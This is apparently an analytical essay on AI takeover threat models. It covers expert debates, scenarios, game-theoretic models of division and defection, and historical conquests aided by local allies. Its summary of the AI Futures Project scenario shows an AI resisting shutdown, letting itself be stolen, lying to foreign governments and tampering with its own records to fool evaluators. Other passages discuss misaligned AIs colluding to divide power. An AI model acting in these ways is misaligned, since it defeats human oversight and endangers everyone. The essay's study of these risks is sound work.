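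### Why not collude with people?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to a different asymmetry. He complains that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and virus detectors in people's buildings. He guesses that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately when they were infected would cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. An AI that expected its attack to fail partway might not attempt it.

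Buterin treats some kinds of human division as protection. His defences work only if local authorities run their own security and aren't all controlled by the leading AI, if that AI cannot hack all of them at once, and if it doesn't control everything people read. Building one dominant "good" AI would remove the others that could resist it if it turned out badly. Cities and countries that quarrel over trade might still make each other safer, because an attacker has to defeat each of them separately.

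Kokotajlo replied that in the bad ending of *AI 2027* nobody knows how to make AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI isn't on people's side either. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought that several misaligned superintelligences could probably cooperate, overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI-assisted coups, then asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some human group. If even one preferred to side with people, it could inform on the others.

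Another participant described what an AI might get for changing sides. If three AIs took over together, each might get a third of the future. One that instead helped people defeat the other two, and got 80 percent in return, would do much better. People might think this a terrible deal, but they would get a fifth of the future rather than nothing.

Finnveden answered that AI systems would probably find some way to talk to each other, that people were unlikely to make a credible offer of such a large share, and that once the systems were capable enough, people would be unable to tell which one was telling the truth. He put the chance that people would make such an offer below 50 percent, even if it would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis went further and said that people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence at all, because they could not enforce it. If they asked the AI for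 tools to check its promises, it would supply tools that didn't work.

Davidson thought people had some advantages as partners, because they have courts and a history of keeping contracts. AI systems planning a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to their owners, which would give them reason to distrust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win for much the same reason. An AI might also be satisfied with far less than 80 percent if each additional resource benefited it less than the last. In that case, a few people could make the offer without waiting for humanity to agree. Finnveden accepted this for an AI that wanted only, say, a large amount of bitcoin. But a few people cannot give AI systems legal rights that later governments won't take away. Finnveden also expected the AIs to make sure each kept some power over the others after a takeover, so they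 wouldn't need to rely on promises.

By the end, Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at pursuing useful deals, and that people might well not. The two still disagreed about how much people could do before then. Their disagreement is partly about timing, because an informer is most valuable while people can still check its evidence and act on it. An AI copy that had saved proof of an attempted escape would convince almost anyone, but one that made an accusation about the hidden purpose of a new kind of computer chip might not.

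### Mixed coalitions and how people could still lose

If AI systems and human factions choose allies by what each can offer, neither has a special reason to ally only with its own kind. A government that expects to lose to a rival may accept help from an AI it doesn't fully trust, and the AI may need that government's computers and soldiers. We should therefore expect mixed coalitions when both populations are divided and need each other's help.

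*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes a conflict of this kind. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent, it secretly joins efforts with the Chinese system. After the American president orders the original shut down, Agent-4 releases itself on the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America got rid of it because it refused to be a tool of American dominance, and offers to help them catch up.

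America threatens sanctions and offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that let inspectors look for Agent-4. Its closest allies accept. More than a dozen other countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, cautiously start using Agent-4. They are afraid of depending on America, so their decision is dangerous but not stupid. America and its allies have help from Elara-3, another company's system that actually shares its developers' aims. Both camps now include people and AI systems, and hardly anyone in either thinks they are fighting humanity.

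This scenario doesn't depend on all AIs being united. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. When Iran attacks an American company's data centre and America responds with restraint, the pair decide to bargain. Elara-3 and the White House agree to let Agent-4 and its partner have three quarters of outer space, and people keep the Earth. The governments that relied on the pair never hear about this part of the agreement. China's leaders and other authoritarian rulers later lose power, and realise too late that their AI allies have betrayed them. Kokotajlo commented that the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

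People could fare much worse if the AI systems won the arms race or the war got out of hand. In the AI Futures Project scenario, systems like Agent-4 have two advantages over loyal ones. They can break laws without asking permission, and they can concentrate on the kinds of attack that are hardest to defend against. Loyal systems have human support and don't have to maintain a false story. But human support helps less if people cannot tell which systems are loyal. In the scenario, an official comparison of Agent-4 and Elara-3 produces no clear answer because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records.

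Human members of the winning coalition wouldn't necessarily be safe either. During the conflict they would have strong reason to give their AI more weapons and authority, since the other coalition was doing the same. Afterwards they might be unable to take these back. Kokotajlo has also pointed to historical conquests in which small forces won with local allies, who then lost their independence. One of Karnofsky's readers made a similar comparison with animals. A war between humans may leave some animals better off, but people still decide what happens to the land those animals live on.

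## Formal models: what division does to the chance of winning

A divided side seems more likely to lose, but it isn't obvious how much more likely, or whether this is always true. Game theorists and others have built simple mathematical models of conflict that help with these questions. We can't use the models to predict what people or AI systems will do, but we can change an assumption and see whether the result still holds.

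### Many small battles

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a political conflict over whether AI should replace human workers. Both sides are human movements. A "pro-human movement" wants to limit AI to uses that help people do their jobs, and an "AI replacement movement", which includes large technology companies, wants to prevent such limits. So the model doesn't directly describe a fight between people and AI systems, although one can apply its arithmetic to such a fight.

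Suppose the pro-human movement has m parts and its opponents have n. The parts are like towns along a road, with a front line where the two territories meet. The movements fight one battle at a time, and the winner of each battle advances by one town. The pro-human movement wins the conflict once it has won n more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost m more than it has won.

Each part fights with an equal share of its movement's strength, which includes money, people, public support and morale. If the opponents have s times as much strength in total, the odds against the pro-human movement in any battle are r to one, where r = sm/n. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

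q = (1 − rᵐ) / (1 − rᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or m/(m + n) if r is exactly 1. For example, if a movement with two parts faces ten parts that are four times as strong in total, r is 0.8. The movement then wins 56 percent of its battles, but has only a 39 percent chance of winning the conflict. Here are the chances for other numbers of parts, always against ten opposing parts:

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Each battle, opponents four times as strong | Whole conflict, opponents four times as strong | Each battle, equal strength | Whole conflict, equal strength |
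|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.20 | below 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Against the stronger opponents, a united movement has a 0.60 chance of winning, while the same people split into five groups have almost none. But the united movement does this well only because its opponents are split into ten groups, each with less than half its strength. If they were united too, its chance would fall to 0.20. For the same reason, people facing AI systems should care at least as much about whether those systems are united as about their own unity.

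When the two movements are equally strong, a movement in three parts does better than a united one. A united movement wins 91 percent of its battles, but if it loses the first one, the conflict is over. A movement in three parts is weaker in each battle, but it has to fall three battles behind before it loses. Each extra part lets the movement absorb one more loss, which helps while it wins most of its battles. Against the stronger opponents, a movement in three parts loses more battles than it wins, so the extra parts mostly delay its defeat.

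This advantage of division is partly an artefact of the model, in which a united movement can lose everything in one battle. Real armies that lose a battle often retreat with most of their soldiers. Park and Tegmark also keep the odds in each battle the same however many parts a movement has lost. Still, division does help in some real cases. If every city has its own power supply, a saboteur has to succeed many times to cut power to all of them. Vitalik Buterin's argument for local defences against AI relies on the same idea.

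Park and Tegmark prove in Proposition 1 that if the opponents are strong enough, complete unity gives the best chance of winning, and the chance falls steadily towards zero as the number of parts grows. This is because q is roughly 1/rⁿ when r is large. Splitting each part in two doubles r, so against ten opposing parts it divides the chance of winning by about 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand. The proposition doesn't give a threshold for the opponents' strength, but with ten opposing parts, one part starts to do better than two when the opponents are slightly more than 2.5 times as strong.

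The amount of luck also matters. Park and Tegmark add a randomness parameter R, which replaces r with its R-th root and so brings each battle closer to a coin toss. If R is 5 and the opponents are four times as strong, two parts have a slightly better chance of winning than one, 0.21 compared with 0.19. Against a much stronger opponent, unity would be best again, unless luck decided everything.

### Why members refuse to unite

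Park and Tegmark model why the movement doesn't unite even though unity is valuable. They assume that each member has to give something up now for greater unity, that the benefits of winning come later, and that any member can veto the change. A member agrees if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, is greater than what that member gives up.

Suppose a member must give up 10 units of value now to unite, and victory would bring them 5 units a year forever. Merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning from 0.39 to 0.60. A member who discounts the future at 5 percent a year values that improvement at about 21 units and agrees to unite. A member who discounts the future at 20 percent values the improvement at about 5 units and refuses. Park and Tegmark call the second kind of member myopic.

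Defeatists refuse because they think paying for unity would be a waste of money. Someone who thinks the opponents are forty times as strong would put even a united movement's chance of winning below one in a million. Complacent members refuse because they think they will win anyway. A member who wrongly believed the two movements were equally strong would calculate that merging two parts into one lowers the chance of winning from 0.96 to 0.90. Park and Tegmark think many digital artists were complacent in 2022, when they heard that image generators were overhyped and decided to wait and see. A year later the programs were much better and many artists had lost work.

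Collaborationists, in Park and Tegmark's sense, expect to benefit if the other movement wins. They would refuse to unite even if it required no sacrifice, and because the model gives every member a veto, a single collaborationist can keep the movement divided. This conclusion depends on the veto, and most alliances don't need everyone's consent. If nine groups can merge without the tenth, the tenth can only withhold its own help.

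Park and Tegmark draw their evidence mainly from military history. In 1796–97 Napoleon had 38,000 soldiers in Italy against 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. He separated the two armies, forced the Piedmontese to surrender and then beat the Austrians. This is a good example of how the model could apply to a real war, but testing the model would also require counting the wars in which a divided side held out and those in which a united side lost everything in one battle.

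### One human player or many

Salib and Goldstein's game has a single player called "humans", so it assumes that people act together and cannot show that they would. It also leaves out two ways people might go wrong.

A company might start a fight that most people would rather avoid. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The owner gets the benefit of replacing it, while the danger that the AI will resist falls on everyone who might step in. People might also fail to fight when they should. Once a dangerous system has escaped, hunting it down is expensive, and each government may hope that another will do it. A single player has neither problem because it bears all the risks and expenses and receives all the benefits.

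Division matters even more in the version of the game that Salib and Goldstein hope to create by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that people and AIs can trade. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each party. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking a peaceful opponent, if future gains count as much as present ones. Neither player then has a reason to break the peace. But a player that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so mutual attack is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

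Suppose lasting peace is worth 6,000 to an AI system. At that value, it does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above one half. If humans are a single player who is 95 percent likely to keep the peace, the AI does not attack. But if there are fourteen companies and governments that could each attack on their own, and each is 95 percent likely not to, the chance that at least one attacks is 51 percent, so the AI attacks them all.

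In this calculation, an attack by one company or government is as bad for the AI as an attack by everyone. The danger would be much smaller if the AI could defend itself against one company without fighting the rest, or if governments could restrain the company. It would also be smaller if peace were worth more. If peace were worth 10,000, it would take 35 such companies and governments to make attacking the better choice for the AI. So people don't need to act as one to be safe partners, but they need some way to stop each other from starting a war.

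Salib and Goldstein see a similar difficulty with many AIs. They oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, because trade might no longer be enough to keep the peace if the systems could freely copy themselves and coordinate with their copies.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) starts from the fact that most conflicts don't end in war, and uses the bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The arithmetic is the same as for two AIs deciding whether to fight or merge. If a war between equals would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, people and AI systems would each expect to get 40 percent by fighting. A settlement could give each side that much and leave 20 percent to bargain over. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* makes the general point that as long as war causes losses,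 both sides prefer some settlements to fighting, whatever their chances of winning.

Explaining a war therefore requires explaining why the two sides couldn't agree on such a settlement. They might disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance in the example above, each expects 48 percent from fighting, and they can still agree. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each wants at least 56 percent, and their demands add up to more than 100 percent. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems. Tests of an AI's abilities don't translate into a chance of winning a war, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and either party might bluff. Some people might also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

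The two parties might also be unable to trust each other's promises, particularly if one is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose people and AI systems have 100 to divide today and another 100 in ten years. Whoever wins a war today gets four fifths of both amounts, and the war destroys the rest. People have a 90 percent chance of winning now but would have only a 20 percent chance later. If they attack now, they can expect 144. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 136, made up of all of the first 100 and 36 of the second, because by then the AIs could expect 64 from fighting. People therefore attack. The AIs would be willing to promise them more, but people know they would have no reason to keep that promise. Goldstein expects such shifts in power because AI systems gain new abilities suddenly and may start improving themselves. An off switch is hard to bargain over for a related reason,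 because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute.

Even after a war has begun, the two parties might want to limit it. Human armies often do this by recognising obvious lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, without having to discuss them. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share enough of these lines. AI systems might have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their computers might be in the middle of our cities. A war that both parties want to limit might then become total.

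### What changes with more than two parties

Goldstein sets aside rivalries between interest groups within a state, since nobody can foresee them. He also says his analysis applies to a lone superintelligence, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. But the number of players is part of the game's structure, and with three players even the basic argument for a settlement can fail.

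Suppose one AI system and two governments have 100 units to divide, and any two of them would certainly defeat the third in a war that destroyed a fifth of the total. The winning pair would get 80, so any pair that has less than 80 between them can gain by attacking. For no pair to gain, the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 240, but they always add up to 200 because each player belongs to two pairs. Some pair therefore has a reason to attack under any division. An equal division would be safe only if war destroyed at least a third of the total.

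This arithmetic doesn't favour an alliance between the two governments. The AI could join either one, and each government might hurry to make it an offer before the other did. War isn't certain, because the winners would have to divide the spoils and each might fear being the next victim. But we can't infer from the two-player model that some peace deal must satisfy everyone.

The governments could also fight each other before any AI was strong enough to take part. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war shortly before one of them develops superintelligence. As before, the risk comes from a shift in power, because a country that will soon be invincible cannot easily reassure its rivals.

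There may be many AIs too, and they would need a way to act together. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes, then pooling their money for research and protection, and finally taxing each other. Without anything like a government, they might still fight a guerrilla war. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways and making them loyal to different countries.

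These measures could make peace harder to negotiate. If the AIs have no common organisation, no AI can promise that the others will stop fighting. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both parties would have a border to respect. But a state would give the AIs the organisation that his other proposals try to prevent. We probably can't keep AIs too divided to win a war but united enough to make peace. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also suggests that AIs might be able to make credible commitments to each other that people can't make. If so, they could settle their own disputes and leave us out.

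### How one defection can lead to the next

In Park and Tegmark's model, the parts of a movement may refuse to unite, but they don't change sides. In the following example, which is only an illustration with invented numbers, they can change sides.

Three equally strong factions face an AI system that is trying to take over. If all three resist, their chance of winning is 0.8. It falls to 0.3 if two resist and to 0.05 if only one does. A faction that resists gets 100 if the resistance wins and nothing otherwise. The AI promises 60 to any faction that joins it. It can keep this promise only if it wins, and even then it may not, so let d be the chance that it keeps the promise if it wins.

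| Factions now resisting | Chance that the resistance wins | What each can expect from resisting | What one of them could expect from joining the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 80 | 42d |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30 | 57d |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 60d |

If all three are resisting, nobody wants to leave. A defector would raise the AI's chance of winning to 0.7 and could expect at most 42, which is much less than 80. Universal resistance is therefore stable even if the AI is perfectly honest.

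But suppose one faction joins the AI anyway and can't go back. Each of the others can now expect only 30 from resisting. If one of them also joins, the AI wins with a chance of 0.95, so joining is worth 57d, which is more than 30 if d is above about 0.53. The last faction would then join too, since joining is better for it at any d above about 0.08. Each faction would end up with at most 60, although it could have expected 80 if none had joined.

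The first faction to defect might do so by mistake, because its leaders believe that AI should rule, or out of fear that the others won't resist. If a faction trusts the AI completely, it does better by resisting only if it thinks each of the others is at least 68 percent likely to resist. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI will cheat, 39 percent is enough. So factions that want exactly the same thing can end up on opposite sides because they are unsure of each other. People who help an AI without knowing it don't make this calculation, but the factions still resisting lose their help all the same.

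Conversely, if people offered a reward to AI systems that informed on their allies, d would be the chance that people kept their word.

### Changing the assumptions

Universal resistance in the example depends on every faction valuing a human victory equally. Suppose one faction expects its rivals to dominate the world afterwards, so that victory is worth only 40 to it. It can expect 32 from resisting and 42d from joining, so it joins if d is above about 0.76. It can make this choice without being mistaken or afraid. A faction can have a great deal to lose from a takeover and still prefer it to victory for its rivals.

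Whether defection spreads depends on how much each faction needs the others. If the chance of winning were 0.8 with three factions, 0.7 with two and 0.5 with one, losing one faction would reduce it only slightly. After the first defection, a second faction could expect 70 from resisting and at most 30 from joining the AI, so it would keep resisting. This agrees with Park and Tegmark's result for equally strong movements. Division does little harm, and may even help, when each faction can resist effectively on its own.

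Threats are a weak deterrent. A threat to take 50 from every defector if the resistance wins raises the value of d at which a second faction leaves only from 0.53 to 0.57, because the one remaining faction could rarely carry it out. The threat deters the first defector more, because two factions would remain to carry it out.

Salib and Goldstein found that their own results could also depend on small changes. They considered a law that stops companies from deleting unwanted AIs but lets them make the AIs work. In the original game, people get 5,000 by attacking an AI that doesn't fight back. Under the law, people keep 3,500 of this and the AI gets 1,500, so the AI prefers obeying to a war that would give it 1,000. The law works only if people keep more than 3,000 and the AI gets more than 1,000. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no law of this kind could meet both conditions, although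 the game would otherwise be the same prisoner's dilemma.

So neither the exact probabilities in these models nor the claim that unity is always best deserves much confidence. Two findings are more reliable. Division does the most damage when the opponent is strong and no part can hold out alone. And a shared interest in winning doesn't keep people together if they doubt each other or believe the enemy's promises. It is hard to estimate how far they should believe an AI's promises, since there has not yet been a conquest by an AI. The nearest evidence comes from human conquerors, who often broke their promises to the local allies who had helped them.

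## Historical cases: small forces that conquered with local allies

### Three conquerors as precedents

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards at a time brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, while a slightly larger Portuguese force seized ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used these conquests to answer the objection that an AI system could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later review of the post, Kokotajlo calls one version of the objection the China argument. According to this argument, an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any person to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any single person and still can't.

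Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents, knows little about the places it invades, and is itself divided.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, took him hostage at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. He then killed the emperor and captured the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca generals. Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. The historian Matthew Restall thinks that without Andean allies, Pizarro's forces would probably not have survived Manco's siege of the city in 1536. Those allies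 grew from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000 during the siege, partly because two of Manco's own brothers changed sides. The conquest began quickly, but Spanish control was complete only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a Portuguese plan to seize the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had. *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (1980) attributes European success largely to local divisions and help, and rejects explanations based on superior morale, diet or technology. At Goa, Afonso employed everyone from dancing girls and musicians to mercenaries with war elephants. But he wanted ports and trade and left the large Asian empires in place, so his campaign is a weaker precedent for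 a takeover than the other two cases.

In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process" in which a conqueror has to persuade people to obey him rather than his rivals. The conqueror can start small and defeat his rivals one at a time, gaining allies with each victory, so he never has to be stronger than everyone else at once. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might similarly begin as a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The side with advisers, a coalition of humans and AIs, would win, but by the end the AIs would be in charge.

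### The conquerors were divided too

Kokotajlo was astonished by how much the conquerors fought each other. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico against his superiors' orders and had to defeat the army they sent to arrest him. Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards while conquering Peru. Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival, and his enemies at home eventually had him demoted.

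Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Europeans off against each other and ended up on top. He partly credits the Europeans' cunning, but thinks other things mattered more, and adds that the Europeans were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". He expects that AI systems could likewise conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other.

This explanation is nearly circular unless we can say which ways mattered. The rival Spaniards may have disagreed about which of them should rule Mexico while agreeing that Spaniards should. A local ruler who helped one Spanish faction defeat another would still have had a Spanish faction to deal with. People who helped one AI system defeat another might likewise still have an AI system to deal with, unless one of the systems preferred a deal with people, which Davidson thought possible.

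### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. After fighting some local groups and allying with others, he reached the city and stayed for months. When a Spanish army twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and enlisted the survivors. But in the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses and took shelter in the city-state of Tlaxcala.

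According to Kokotajlo, by the final assault in May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, while the Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Local warriors therefore made up almost all of the attacking army, with at most about one Spaniard for every eighty of them. If the lower figures are right, the two armies were about the same size.

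Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, took these figures from Wikipedia, and the wide ranges show how uncertain they are. Historians do support the general picture. In *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, the archaeologist David Carballo writes that Tlaxcala alone supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. He calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood", and credits Restall with identifying it as one of the myths of the conquest. According to Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's 2019 review of Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, only 250 Spaniards first entered Tenochtitlan, many of them badly injured.

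### Why Tlaxcala joined the Spaniards

In September 1519, Tlaxcala's army and its neighbouring Otomi allies fought Cortés in at least two battles. Tlaxcala's rulers decided only after these battles that he would be more useful as an ally.

Tlaxcala's decision to ally with the Spaniards made sense given what its rulers knew. Tlaxcala had kept out of the Aztec empire for decades, and the Aztecs were still its neighbors. The Spaniards had unfamiliar weapons and were too few to seem likely to rule the whole country. Tlaxcala's rulers could also judge what an alliance might lead to from the empires they had seen. According to Carballo, a dominant city-state in central Mexico typically taxed its subjects and demanded that they accept its supremacy, but it didn't try to run their politics, religion or economy. Spain was starting to build an empire that did try to run these things. Even if Tlaxcala's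 rulers had considered that the Spaniards might dominate them, they would probably have imagined something much milder than what happened.

In the earlier example with three factions, each faction had to guess whether the AI would keep its promise. Tlaxcala's rulers also had to guess what the promise meant, and they guessed wrong because they and the Spaniards had different ideas of what an alliance was. People who made a deal with an AI system could make the same mistake even if the AI never told an outright lie.

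Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region, violating treaties they had signed. This is a little too simple for Tlaxcala. It spent the rest of the century as a partly self-governing "Indian Republic", and its soldiers later helped the Spaniards in wars from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. So it gained something from choosing the winning side, though far less than its rulers had probably hoped.

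The Tlaxcalans also had to keep reminding Spain of their services. The historian Diego Muñoz Camargo, of mixed Spanish and native ancestry, sailed to Spain to present the king with a history in which Tlaxcala had always been loyal. Its pictures show local people bringing Cortés turkeys on his arrival, and leave out the battles. An Otomi map from the same century shows gifts, but also bearded horsemen beheading people. The Tlaxcalans had as much reason to exaggerate their friendship with the Spaniards as Cortés had to exaggerate his own importance.

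### Who was leading whom?

In Restall's account, as Cañizares-Esguerra summarises it, Cortés was a mediocre commander who often wasn't in charge, even of the Spaniards. Their captains made the main decisions, and his Tlaxcalan allies chose the army's route to Tenochtitlan, including a detour to the city of Cholula, where the army massacred the local lords. Historians had struggled to explain this massacre. Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans wanted revenge because Cholula had recently left an alliance with them to join the Aztecs.

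Restall also denies that Cortés ruled the empire by holding its emperor, Montezuma, hostage, as Kokotajlo says he did. He thinks Montezuma brought the Spaniards to his palaces, near his zoo, to add them to his collection of curiosities. In his account, the final siege was a war between factions of the Nahua, the people to whom both the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans belonged. Leading families of Texcoco, another important city, had changed sides and allied with Tlaxcala.

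Cañizares-Esguerra finds most of this convincing, but he thinks Restall contradicts himself. Restall blames the cruelty of the war on the arrival of the Spaniards. This turns the local people back into passive victims, although by Restall's own account Tlaxcalan and Texcocan lords led some of the massacres.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors won largely because experience had made them better at strategy and diplomacy, and he expects superior intelligence to give an AI the same advantage. If Restall is right and the Tlaxcalans were making many of the decisions, Cortés's victory is weaker evidence for this part of Kokotajlo's argument. But that isn't very reassuring, because it would mean that outsiders can end up ruling a country without a brilliant plan, just by being useful to one faction in a war the faction already wanted to fight.

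### The dispute over disease

Smallpox reached central Mexico during the war and killed people on every side. Soon after Kokotajlo published his post, Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that he had neglected imported diseases. Kokotajlo added a note limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew the note, saying that three long history books had convinced him he was right the first time.

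Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had succeeded without help from disease, and that even if the Aztec and Inca empires had been 90 percent smaller, they would still have enormously outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett answered that numbers matter less if a society is in complete disarray. If a small force can conquer only such a society, we should worry most about whatever causes the disarray, and we can't assume that an AI will appear at a time like that. Kokotajlo thought that ordinary civil wars and rebellions would be enough, since an outsider needs only a local faction that wants to overthrow the government.

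The political scientist J. C. Sharman gives disease a larger role. According to a StrategyPage review of his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak*, he thinks it was more decisive in the Americas than military superiority. The order of events in Mexico partly supports both views. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, before smallpox spread through the country, so disease can't explain why he found allies. But it might help explain why he won the siege and why his allies couldn't get rid of the Spaniards afterwards.

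### India: a foreign company with a local army

The British conquest of India relied on local soldiers for much longer. John Robert Seeley (1883), in *The Expansion of England*, asked how a country of about twelve million people, often at war in Europe, could have conquered two hundred million without raising taxes or noticing any loss of men. He answered that most of the army was Indian and that India paid for it. The English East India Company, a private trading company, had hired the soldiers and trained them in European methods. The shares in the last column follow from his figures.

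| Year | European soldiers | Indian soldiers | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 9,000 | 45,000 | 17% |
| 1808 | 25,000 | 130,000 | 16% |
| 1857, at the time of the great uprising | 45,000 | 235,000 | 16% |
| Early 1880s, under the British Crown | 65,000 | 135,000 | about a third |

The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives a higher total of 250,000 for the early nineteenth century, and also describes the vast majority as Indian. At the Battle of Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. Seeley pointed out that Indians usually outnumbered Europeans in the Company's army in these early battles. He argued that if such victories proved one Englishman was worth many Indians, as British writers liked to claim, they also proved that one of the Company's Indian soldiers was worth just as many.

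The Company offered these soldiers good pay, pensions, land and a respected position, and didn't have to deceive them or promise them a kingdom. Seeley thought this worked because wars between Indian states had created a large class of professional soldiers who would serve any government, and many of those governments were already foreign. He contrasted this with Napoleon, who could persuade Bavaria to fight Austria but couldn't hire an army of Germans and conquer Germany with it.

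Once the Company had some territory, it could use the revenue to take more. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province, and by the mid-1850s it governed two thirds of the subcontinent. Each success provided the means for the next, as in the process Kokotajlo describes, though here it took about a century.

In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and some Indian rulers and thousands of civilians joined them. But other Indian troops, including the Company's armies from Madras and Bombay, helped defeat the uprising. Afterwards the British raised the proportion of European soldiers. They also stopped relying on high-caste Hindus from the Ganges Valley, who had dominated the rebellious Bengal army, and recruited Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims, Gurkhas and others instead. A conqueror who depends on local soldiers is vulnerable if they turn against him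 together, and these changes were meant to make that less likely.

### When "natives" became a side

Some Mexicans later called the Tlaxcalans traitors, which Carballo also regards as a myth. Tlaxcala had its own allies and enemies, and before the conquest nobody had asked its people to be loyal to all the inhabitants of Mexico. Spanish rule gave Tlaxcalans and Aztecs a common position as "Indians". If Mexico's peoples ever became one side against the Spaniards, they did so too late to prevent the conquest.

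Seeley made a similar claim about India. He thought its people had no jealousy of foreigners because "there was no India, and therefore, properly speaking, no foreigner". Seeley was a defender of the British Empire, and it suited him to describe the conquest as something India had done to itself. The troop numbers don't depend on his politics, but his claim that Indians had almost no common feeling needs support from other sources.

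Unlike the Tlaxcalans, people today already have the idea of humanity as a group, and they know that AI systems aren't part of it. But the Tlaxcalans could also see that the Spaniards were strange, with their beards, horses and unknown language, while the Aztecs were neighbours who spoke the same language as they did. Tlaxcala's rulers still preferred to side with the Spaniards, because the Aztecs had been trying to conquer them. Governments that fear each other could side with AI systems for the same reason.

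### Where outsiders failed or did not try

Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases to fit his conclusion. The Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, so there weren't many similar empires that other Spaniards could have failed to conquer. He also predicted from these two cases that he would find a third in the same period, and on the morning he began writing he found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. The prediction deserves some credit, but he was looking for another success. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that had wandered around the Americas and mostly starved. He didn't have a full answer for the rest of the world.

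Sharman's work suggests that a fairer sample of cases would look less impressive. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, he attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution partly to local allies but especially to Europeans' "deference to powerful non-Western polities". Where Europeans met a strong state, they usually asked for permission to trade. In her 2019 review of *Empires of the Weak*, Sarah Kinkel notes that European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of local powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires. When European states sent large professional armies against the Ottoman Empire, they lost more often than they won.

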